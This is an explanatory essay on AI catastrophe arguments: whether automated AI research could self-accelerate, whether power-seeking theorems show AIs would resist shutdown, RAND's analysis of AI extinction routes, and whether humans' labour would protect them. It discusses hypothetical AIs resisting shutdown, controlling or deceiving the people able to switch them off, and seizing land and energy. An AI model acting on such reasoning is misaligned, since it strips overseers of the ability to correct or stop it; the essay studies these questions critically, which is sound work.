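Self-reports deserve particular suspicion here. When METR ran a controlled experiment with experienced programmers in early 2025, AI made them slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but that result is a good reason to run another experiment instead of another survey. In tests of the models themselves, they generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a piece of software run better, but they do badly at complicated debugging.

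### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues combine these figures to ask whether AI's progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. The answer depends on a product of three quantities:

$$r\times(\text{extra research per gain in capability})\times(\text{extra capability per gain in software}).$$

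If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. If it is below 1, AI still speeds up its own development, but progress would slow without more people and chips from outside. In Eth and Davidson's scenario, the last two factors multiply to 1, so the product equals $r$.

Cunningham and colleagues put $r$ at about 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the resources for improving it have both roughly tripled each year. Their figure is lower than most of the estimates above, partly because they count growing computing power as well as people as research effort. They estimate the third factor at 6.5. The second factor therefore has to exceed about 0.15, so each extra point on the Epoch index must make research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

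The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude of February 2025, when, as far as anyone could tell, AI gave engineers almost no help. If the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported is right, research productivity rose about 9% with each point. The whole product is then a little under 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues stress that this calculation is very rough, and other figures they cite can change the result. One estimate has AI software becoming ten times as efficient each year instead of three. That would raise $r$ to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is less than the 9% gain. But they think the 4-times speed-up is very likely too high. If the true figure is 2, at the top of METR's survey, the gain per point is only about 4%, well below either threshold. The feedback probably wasn't self-sustaining by September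 2026, but nobody has measured it well enough to be sure. Cunningham and colleagues also think the feedback is getting stronger.

They also turn Chalmers's doubt about different abilities into a prediction. They think an acceleration is most likely in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, and may not spread to others. It could also come in spurts. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, no amount of AI research can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Once AIs have used up such improvements, progress will depend on the parts of the work that they are worse at.

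This would fit the achievements of 2026 fairly well, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in such a field. A machine that improved without limit at mathematics and programming would be very strange and perhaps very dangerous, especially to computer networks, but it might still be mediocre at running a company.

### The warning from twenty-two researchers

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity and cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

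Their main reason is the size of the workforce. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and a company could add the equivalent of millions by running copies of a good enough model. But the first such models may be slow and expensive. Eth and Davidson consider that an AI might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until the software became more efficient.

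The paper also uses the growth model. 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese account of the paper, reports its estimate of $r$ as about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three fields of AI research. If AI did all the research and returns like these continued, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The model above gives a tenfold acceleration in 18 months with these values of $r$ only if the first doubling takes between about two and six months. That isn't outlandish, since Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software already doubles in efficiency about every six months. The larger assumption is that $r$ stays the same once the supply of new chips can no longer keep up with the AIs. Chan and colleagues think the feedback could overcome such frictions. But according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο*, they accept that limited hardware, work that is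 hard to automate or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion.

The paper is significant partly because Pachocki and Clark, who signed it, can see unpublished results at two of the leading companies. That makes their concern more informative than an outsider's, although those companies also gain if investors believe that their products are about to improve themselves. In May, Clark had given a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. People without that access have been more doubtful. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Both groups made their forecasts before the jump in Anthropic's figures.

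### Whether people would let it happen

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an explosion was motivation, rather than diminishing returns or physics. People might decide against building AI+, or prevent others from building it. The machines might also decline to build successors, either because their makers designed them that way or because they saw it wasn't in their interest. A machine that wants to preserve its goals would have good reason to hesitate, since it might not be able to predict what its successor would want any better than its makers could predict what it would want. But if the first AI+ were keen to build a better one, later machines' reluctance might not matter.

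Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI progress depends on ever more computing power, such cancellations will slow it. They would matter much less in an intelligence explosion that needed no new hardware.

On 22 November, the day after the Riemann proof was certified, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote that superintelligence was arriving. He called AI research "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis". He concluded that AI would soon be able to automate its own development, and that people would find it nearly impossible to control a machine 1,000 times smarter than a human (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

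Wang's comparison with the Riemann hypothesis proves less than he thinks. Problems that are hard for people aren't always hard for machines. Claude's proof also had a checker that could reject every wrong step, while an idea in AI research may take weeks of expensive computing to test and still give an unclear answer. Wang himself wrote that AI now mainly lacks context, know-how and knowledge of particular fields, and those gaps could hold up its research however clever it became.

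He denied that the outcome is inevitable and wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all AI companies to use most of their computing power for serving customers rather than for self-improvement. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of the warning but complained that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop, according to Common Dreams. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the premise, writing that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies in the people who control the software.

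## Do most goals lead to seeking power over humans?

Wang's fear of an uncontrollable machine assumes the machine would do something people wanted to stop. The argument for doom is meant to show that it would, even if we don't know its goal. Bostrom held that survival, resources and a few other means would help an agent reach almost any goal, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Most recent philosophical work on the subject criticizes that inference or tries to repair it.

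### Useful, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him reach his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he would probably fail.

The difference is easy to write down. Let $u_0$ be how well things go for an agent, by its own standards, if it makes no bid for power. Let $u_1$ be how well they go if it tries and succeeds, and $u_2$ if it tries and fails. Power is useful to the agent if $u_1$ is greater than $u_0$. But if its chance of success is $q$, a bid for power is worth making only if

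$$q\,u_1+(1-q)\,u_2>u_0.$$

Suppose an agent values successfully seizing power over humans at 1 and failing at 0. If its prospects without trying are worth 0.3, it should try if its chance of success is above 30%. If they are worth 0.99, it should try only if that chance is above 99%.

A superintelligence might be that sure, and might see few drawbacks to getting power. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody who doesn't know a superintelligence's desires can assume that it would see few. A machine that wanted to calculate the digits of pi might not want to interrupt its calculations to conquer anyone.

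Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent usually cares about more than one thing. Thorstad could use the money from a bank robbery, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the formula, the harm he would do makes $u_1$ lower than $u_0$, so no chance of success is high enough to justify the robbery. He concludes that the argument for doom requires that many intelligent agents be likely to pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. This is a much stronger claim than that power is useful.

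### Three outcomes against one

The best-known attempt to prove that most goals favour power is a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The theorem is about an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward. The agent is optimal, meaning that it always acts to earn the most reward over time.

Suppose such an agent can either let someone switch it off permanently or stay on and settle into any one of three other outcomes. Suppose also that it cares only about where it ends up, and that the value of each of the four outcomes is drawn independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. If staying on could lead to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

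The theorem doesn't need a random draw. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest value in 6 of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in 18. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" goals favour keeping options open, they mean that, whatever the values are, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the side with more options as favour the other side.

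"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of goals. Suppose an agent can choose among three outcomes if it stays on, but gets only one if it is switched off. If each outcome's value is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a single outcome is worth 1/2 on average, while the best of three is worth 3/4. The agent therefore has more power if it stays on. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. A player who avoids the ghosts can still reach thousands of long-run patterns of play, while a player who dies is stuck with one. Most ways of rewarding the player therefore favour staying alive, even if they look nothing like the game's own score.

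The result about shutdown applies to agents that care about the distant future nearly as much as the present. An agent that cared only about the next state would have just two options to compare, being off and being on, and would be equally likely to prefer either. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its world, which is rarely true outside games. And it doesn't mention people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but admit that they "do not yet formally understand" when seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone else.

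### Which goals training produces

The figure of three in four assumes that every arrangement of values is equally likely, but training makes some more likely than others. If 90% of the goals that training produces rank obeying a shutdown request first, and the other 10% vary as before, carrying on is best for three-quarters of that 10%, or 7.5% of all goals. If 90% instead rank first a task that requires the machine to stay on, the share rises to 97.5%. The theorem holds in both cases, but the share depends on which goals training produces, which the theorem doesn't cover.

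Even a 7.5% chance would not be very comforting. If companies trained ten systems, each with an independent 7.5% chance of having such a goal, the chance that at least one had it would be about 54%.

Thorstad uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to shuffle his values so that he prefers a crime, but makes him hardly any more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligence with decent training would be in a similar position, because its developers didn't pick its values by shuffling them.

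He also shows that the count depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. He imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland contained nine outcomes in the example above, staying out of it would be best in only 3 cases out of 12. Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers would have an easy way to make them safe. Or they could reply that a clever agent would see all nine outcomes as much the same, but then counting outcomes isn't a good guide to what an agent would do.

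This is a strong objection to relying on the count alone. A defender can still argue that an AI needs to be running to do nearly anything a company would want from it, but that is a claim about the goals companies try to instil, not about most possible goals.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have tried to account for training in the mathematics. According to Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), they consider only goals consistent with how an agent behaved in training, and argue that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to the question of how a trained AI would behave, but it is still a proof about a set of goals, not an experiment. Its relevance depends on what the training covered. If the agent had often faced shutdown requests in training and obeyed them, fewer goals that favour resistance would be consistent with that behaviour.

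Alex Turner has changed his mind about what his theorem shows. A critic had told him that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. Turner disagreed at the time, but later called his focus on them a serious error that had made his work much less useful. Training a network with rewards doesn't necessarily make it seek reward, so the behaviour that would earn the most reward may be a poor guide to what a trained system does. He still thinks the theorem has interesting implications for an agent that plans using an internal utility function. It is unclear whether today's models contain anything like that.

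In 2022 he and Prasad Tadepalli had already dropped the unrealistic assumption that the agent is optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* argues that most goals lead an agent to seek power if it is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its goal redirects it to different outcomes. This covers many agents that plan badly or learn from experience. But "most" still means most settings of the goal, so the result doesn't tell us which goals training produces.

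### A machine with random desires

Gallow takes the idea of a random goal more literally. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes we know nothing about her desires. We don't expect her to like any possible world more than another, and she is as likely to like a given world more than average as less. Knowing how much she likes one world also doesn't help us predict how much she likes another.

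In a one-off choice between two acts, such a Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. She values an act that is certain to lead to a particular world as much as she values that world. The value of a gamble between several worlds is an average of their values to her, so a gamble is less often the best option and less often the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, this makes her chances of choosing each of three acts 38%, 33% and 29%.

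He finds two other biases. Sia tends to preserve her desires, as Bostrom expected, and to choose acts that will give her more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, resources, new technology or greater intelligence. Survival could even leave more to chance than death would, if Sia would disrupt everything around her. He concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" the view that a superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

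Gallow shows that rationality doesn't push an agent with random desires towards disaster, but such an agent would still be very dangerous. If Sia had to choose once between disempowering humanity and leaving it alone, she would be equally likely to do either. Gallow also proves that when she has three options, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that Gallow's paper deals mostly with one-off decisions, while a dangerous bid for power would involve a long series of them. They don't think his brief treatment of such series contradicts Bostrom. Another problem is that Gallow treats Sia's feelings about different worlds as unrelated. An agent that wants paperclips will like a world with a million of them about as much as a world with a million and one, and will prefer a world with a billion to either. Resources are more useful for goals with this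 pattern than for Gallow's random desires.

Gallow chose the most natural probabilities he could think of, trying to be charitable to Bostrom. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a discussion of his draft, he invited critics who dislike them to propose better ones. The challenge is fair, but the best answer would come from studying trained systems rather than from another assumption about all possible minds.

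Even the claim that agents tend to preserve their goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that an agent can be perfectly rational in choosing means to its goals without preserving those goals. But an agent that plans far ahead and judges the future by its current goals would still have a reason to protect them.

### When more power is plainly better

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to defend what is true in Bostrom's claim against critics such as Gallow and Thorstad (*What power seeking theorems do not show*). Like Gallow, he considers an agent with random goals, but he assumes less about them. His assumptions are that swapping outcomes does not change the probabilities of goals, that no goal is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

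For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. "Wider" can mean several things, and he proves a different result for each:

| What the stronger position offers | What a random agent does when choosing between the two |
|---|---|
| Everything the weaker one offers, and something more | Chooses the stronger position more often than not |
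| An improvement on the weaker one whatever the agent wants | Almost certainly chooses the stronger position |
| Everything the weaker one would offer if some outcomes swapped places, and something more | Is at least as likely to choose the stronger position |
| An improvement in every direction on that swapped version | Chooses the stronger position more often than not |

Survival usually fits the first row, because an agent that stays alive can do nothing and get much the same result as if it had died. Free information fits that row too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money and computing power come close to the second row if they help with almost any goal.

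Some of this is true nearly by definition. Gallow objects that if "power" means the ability to get what you want without any downside, then power is useful only in the sense that birthday candles with no downside are. Tarsney replies that his results also have implications for behaviour. For example, an agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is better in every respect.

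The bigger limitation is that real choices are rarely like this, because most options close off something that another would leave open. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible position by power can predict what random agents prefer. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have one of two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of its favourite outcome to 50%, leaving the other three at one in six each.

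An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster should rule out the disaster, which guarantees it a good result. Raising the chance of a favourite outcome to 50% would still leave a one in six chance of disaster. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes should raise the chance of that outcome to 50%, because ruling out another would give it only a one in three chance. Neither kind of power is better for both agents, so we can't predict which one an agent will choose without knowing something about what it wants.

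This problem mostly disappears if an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost certainly. That chance would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do very well without such power or had to give up a great deal to get it. In a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for that much power and seeking it is dangerous, Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power may not help us much to predict what AIs will do. His result therefore supports the argument for doom mainly in the case of a single machine with no serious rivals, where Bostrom had already made the argument strongest.

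### From some power to the removal of humanity

An AI could have enormous power without taking any from people. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without taking power from the others. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

The argument that an AI seeking power would remove humanity needs several more premises. The AI must want something that people would prevent or that uses up what they need, and want enough of it to leave them without control. It must care too little about people for the harm to deter it. Removing them must serve it better than persuading, bargaining with or avoiding them. It must also be able to remove them, which Carlsmith treats as a separate question from whether AIs would seek power.

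Thorstad focuses on how badly misaligned an AI would have to be to threaten humanity. An AI that valued people's green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. A dangerous AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that the harm hardly counted. He accepts that training can go wrong. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys for their own sake and ignored the chests. But he thinks such mistakes become smaller and rarer as systems learn from more varied experience, and he knows of none as large as the argument for doom requires.

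One of his examples is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's story of an AI that has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. That is good evidence that a language model wouldn't misunderstand the instruction so crudely, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do with real power, because a system can give the right answer without caring about it.

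Clark argues that an AI might seek power over people even if it cares about them. An AI whose goal includes human welfare has a strong reason not to kill everyone, but it may still have a reason to make sure nobody ever overrides it. It could do that by becoming indispensable or by influencing the few people in charge. Suppose its goal adds up the welfare of eight billion people, and a thousand of them can switch it off. Even if controlling those thousand people ruined their lives, the loss would be about one part in eight million of the total.

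An early shutdown hurts any goal that takes time, so Clark doesn't need to assume anything about random goals. But he concedes to Gallow that we can't make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. His argument also assumes that the AI considers its goal settled and sees no value in being corrected. An AI that was unsure what it should want could have a reason to let people stop it, because their decision might reveal a mistake.

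If Clark is right, the argument that an AI would disempower humanity requires fewer premises than the argument that it would cause extinction, because an AI could leave people unharmed and the off switch in place while making sure that nobody ever wanted to press it.

### Machines that want little, or only for a while

Gallow gives the example of a Sia whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Taking over the world first would keep you waiting, so she has no reason to do it. She does have a reason to avoid being switched off, but only until you have your milk.

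A short horizon makes a slow takeover much less attractive. If an agent values a reward 10% less for each day it has to wait, a reward 60 days away has to be about 556 times as large as one today to be worth as much. At 1% a day, it has to be only about 1.8 times as large. So an agent can be impatient by human standards and still find a two-month plan worthwhile. Either discount rate would hardly affect a plan that takes an hour.

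Limited goals also reduce the incentive to seek power. An agent that wants 32 paperclips and is 99.9% sure it already has them can gain almost nothing from more power. If it would lose the paperclips in a failed takeover, it should try only if it is more than 99.9% sure of succeeding. Bostrom's worry about endless rechecking therefore applies mainly to a machine that risks almost nothing by rechecking. A slight aversion to harming people or wasting effort could be enough to stop such a machine.

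The 2022 theorem also covers agents that accept any good-enough outcome, so they aren't automatically safe. Suppose such an agent has random tastes and picks at random from the outcomes it finds good enough. In the earlier example, no outcome has an advantage, so the agent still carries on in three cases out of four. If it instead accepts a shutdown whenever being off is good enough, and that is true for half of its possible goals, it carries on at most half the time. Low ambitions help much more when the agent is also content to let people decide.

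Another approach is to give an agent incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor rates them equal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed this as a way to make AIs safe to shut down. Clark accepts that his argument, which assumes that an agent can rank every outcome, would not apply to such an agent.

Much of the argument might therefore not apply to an AI with limited goals, if developers can build one and resist the incentives to give it open-ended goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect agents with limited goals, or with a collection of habits rather than a single goal, to be less inclined to seek extreme power. But they note that nobody has yet confirmed this experimentally in complex environments.

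## Would it need humans, and would that protect them?

An AI that wanted power over people would still have a practical reason to keep some of them alive, because software runs on machines that people make and maintain. Miners dig up the metals, engineers and factory workers turn them into chips, and technicians run the power stations and replace failed parts. If everyone died tomorrow, most data centres would probably stop within days or weeks, as fuel ran out and faults went unrepaired.

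For now, people are useful to any AI that wants to keep running. But an AI that needs chip engineers and electricians doesn't need eight billion people, and it could get those workers' help by paying, deceiving or threatening them. An AI with long-term plans also has a reason to end its dependence, because the people who keep it running could decide to stop.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

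In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether an AI that set out to kill every human could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of everyone as extinction, because a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would not qualify, since it would leave more than 800,000 alive.

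They examined three threats:

| Threat | What the team concluded | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too spread out |
| Engineered disease | They couldn't rule out extinction | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | It could make Earth uninhabitable | Somebody would have to hide a huge industrial effort |

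The last result nearly refuted the RAND team's hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team calling deliberate heating "a true extinction threat", although they found it unclear what AI would contribute.

In all three cases, the team thought an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing, and the ability to survive without human maintainers. The last ability matters because the killing would take a long time. Once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down", while people in remote places would still be alive.

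Vermeer's team concluded that extinction from these threats isn't plausible unless somebody intends it, and that even then the obstacles are large. Vermeer doesn't call it impossible, though, and he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. According to *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, the team also found that AI couldn't cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", but that this could change if governments make AI part of the decision to launch or if an AI breaks into the systems.

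The RAND study is good evidence that a sudden massacre would be hard to complete. It is less relevant to the indifferent machine that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which could cause extinction without aiming to. If such a machine already controlled the world and kept building over farmland, people could die out as other species do when they lose their habitat. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, argues in its reply to RAND that once people had lost control, an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans, so it wouldn't need a quick method. That is true, but the reply assumes the AI has already taken control, and most of the obstacles RAND describes come before that.

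### Robots that build robots

Soares expects machines to stop needing human upkeep. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a CNN story from September 2026, he describes robots that can build power plants and the factories that make more robots as "a new mechanical life form". He thinks people would at some point "silently cross the point of no return". If people then wanted to turn the AIs off, the AIs could decide to turn the people off instead.

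If 1,000 robots could build another 1,000 in a year, and their number kept doubling every year, there would be about a billion after 20 years. But they could keep up this rate only if they made every part themselves. If they still needed chips from a factory that people ran, the factory's output would limit their growth. The most advanced chips would probably be among the last things they learned to make, since a single machine for printing the finest circuits has more than 100,000 parts. Human labour could therefore still be essential when robots did 99% of the work, and then stop being essential quite suddenly.

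Nobody is close to building robots that could replace the people who maintain AI systems. Elon Musk wants to build self-replicating robots, but his company has repeatedly missed its target dates for selling its humanoid robot, Optimus. The delays suggest that replacing human upkeep may take longer than planned, but they don't show whether it is possible. In a paper on robotics, RAND researchers warn that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", though they still expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

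An AI might also use people to do physical tasks for it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, told CNN that a superintelligence could trick someone into making a deadly virus. Soares suggested that it could use an automated laboratory instead. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, was doubtful. He compared the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model, and said that if biology were so easy to engineer, designing drugs would be easy too. He also said that information about chemical weapons is already public, but laws and controls on supplies have kept such weapons rare. Xing was the only sceptic with training in biology whom CNN quoted, so his expert opinion may not represent the profession's.

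Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a similar objection about nuclear weapons, whose control systems have no connection to the public internet. Soares answered that he is worried about an AI that "can start from almost nothing" and invent something better than existing weapons, not about one that needs to take them. Xing calls this sort of appeal to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving". Stuart Russell defends it in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* by saying that chimpanzees probably couldn't give you all the right answers if you asked them how humans could wipe them out.

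Russell is right that a method can exist without people foreseeing it. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without predicting any of its moves. But the program starts with as many pieces as the beginner, and from a bad enough position even perfect play loses. An AI's starting position would depend largely on how much money, machinery and access people had already given it. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, a professor complains that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power, because anyone covering the planet with factories would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and protesters. These obstacles would hold up an AI that still needed people to cooperate, but would do little to stop one that had its own robots and could ignore the courts.

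### Trading with a superior machine

Even if robots learned to run everything, there is an economic reason to think people could still be useful. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, discusses a common analogy in which humans are to the AI as ants are to humans. Some people argue that the AI would trade with us even then, because it has opportunity costs, meaning that an hour it spends on one task can't be spent on another.

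The economist David Ricardo worked out the principle in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Imagine a machine that is far better than a person at both designing components and repairing equipment:

| | Designs in a day | Repairs in a day | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose the machine needs 100 repairs a day. If it does them itself, it gives up the 1,000 designs it could have made that day. If it hires 50 people and pays two designs for each repair, it spends 200 designs and keeps 800. Each person earns four designs a day instead of the one they could have made alone. Any price between half a design and ten designs per repair would benefit both sides.

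The person is worse at repairs than the machine but has a comparative advantage in them, because the person gives up less design work to make each repair. The machine could be at least a million times better at everything and still gain from the trade, as long as its lead was larger in designing than in repairing.

### When the pay is too low to live on

The principle says that trade is better for both sides than no trade. It doesn't say that people can live on what they earn.

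The example also assumes there is only one machine, so each repair it does means ten fewer designs. If its owner can add a second machine, a repair costs only a hundredth of the daily cost of building and running that machine. A person does two repairs a day, so nobody would pay that person more than 2% of the daily cost. If the second machine costs \$5,000 a day, the person can earn at most \$100 a day. If competition and better technology bring the cost down to \$50, the most they can earn is \$1.

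The cost of keeping a person alive can't fall so easily. A human body runs on about 100 watts of food energy, which would cost about 25 cents a day as electricity. But people need food, and crops turn only a small part of the sunlight they receive into it. The world has roughly 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A solar farm of that size would produce about 20 kilowatts on average, 200 times what a person's body uses. If machines could earn more with that electricity than the person could earn by working, the landowner would make more money by renting the land to the machines.

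Something like this happened to horses. Around 1915 the United States had about 26 million horses and mules, and farmers used roughly a quarter of their harvested land to feed them. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work, about three million were left. Horses could still pull as well as before, and there was probably always some price at which it was worth hiring one, but the economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out that this price no longer covered their feed.

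Some differences between people and horses could protect people. Horses owned no land or shares, couldn't vote and had no say in whether anyone bred more of them. Much of the economy also exists to give people what they want, and some people will pay extra for a human teacher or musician. The number of horses in the United States fell by almost nine-tenths. It has since recovered to about seven million, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping horses rather than because they need them for work.

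### Restrepo's economy

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) examines what might happen to wages if machines could do all economically valuable work. He calls work "bottleneck" if growth would stall without it and "supplementary" if it wouldn't. As computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, but it may permanently leave some of the supplementary work to people. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks much of today's work may never be automated because it isn't important enough, and the computing power may go to more pressing problems, such as reducing existential risks.

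This is close to the trade with ants, and Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading the paper as a formal version of it. In the long run, Restrepo finds, output depends on computing power and labour in a simple way. Let $C$ be the amount of computing power, $L$ the number of workers, $k$ the computing power needed to do one worker's job and $a$ the output from each unit of computing power. A simplified form of his result is

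$$\text{output}\approx a\,(C+kL).$$

If it takes $k$ units of computing power to replace a worker, and each unit adds $a$ to output, then a worker adds $ak$, and the wage settles at the value of the computing power that would replace them. Labour's share of all income is $kL/(C+kL)$, where $L$ is the number of workers and $C$ is the amount of computing power. This share approaches zero as computing power grows. It is 1% when there is 99 times as much computing power as it would take to replace every worker.

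Workers' share can shrink without their wage falling. In this formula, the wage stays at $ak$ however much computing power there is. That wage could be comfortable if people's work took a lot of computing to reproduce. But the formula leaves out land. If machines push up the price of food, the same wage buys less of it.

In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) summarise Restrepo as arguing that growth would no longer depend on human labour. In his account, the economy would hardly slow down if everyone stopped working. People could still live well on rents, dividends or government payments, but only if others respected their property and kept paying them.

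### When taking is cheaper

Trade makes sense for the machine only when it would gain less by taking what people have. About ten hectares of cropland feed the 50 people in the example. If the machine covered that land with solar panels, it could run about 100 more machines at ten kilowatts each and make up to 100,000 extra designs a day, compared with 800 from hiring the people.

These numbers are invented, and the panels and machines would cost something, but the numbers show why it can be misleading to ask whether human labour has any value to an AI. A selfish AI would compare the value of that labour with its net gain from seizing the land and energy that keep people alive. Companies mostly trade with people instead of robbing them because of the police, their own reputations and their staff's consciences. Salib and Goldstein's plan to give AIs legal rights is meant to keep peace more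 profitable than war, but it protects people less as the AI becomes surer of winning.

### A small share of the sunlight

Perhaps an AI powerful enough to take everything wouldn't need to take the Earth. Sunlight spreads in every direction, and the share that reaches the Earth is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the same distance. If $R$ is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and $d$ its distance from the Sun (150 million km), the share is

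$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}\approx 4.5\times10^{-10},$$

or less than one part in two billion. An AI that could build solar collectors in space could have nearly all the rest and let people keep the planet.

Yudkowsky answered this argument in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He observed that Bernard Arnault, then worth about \$170 billion, would not give you \$77 just because he could easily afford it. That sum is the same share of his fortune as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky's point is that being able to spare something easily isn't a reason to give it up. A machine that placed no value on human survival would not give up even the smallest amount of resources for it.

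This is right about a machine that doesn't care about people at all. But Arnault might well pay \$77 to save the life of a stranger in front of him, and here the \$77 would save everyone on Earth. Paul Christiano has argued in online debates with Soares that an AI might care about people very slightly, and that this could be enough for it to spare them. Suppose an AI values the Sun's entire output at 1 and humanity's survival at $w$. If sparing the Earth only means giving up the sunlight that reaches it, the AI will do so whenever $w$ is above $4.5\times10^{-10}$. An AI that valued humanity's survival a billionth as much as the Sun's output would therefore leave people alone.

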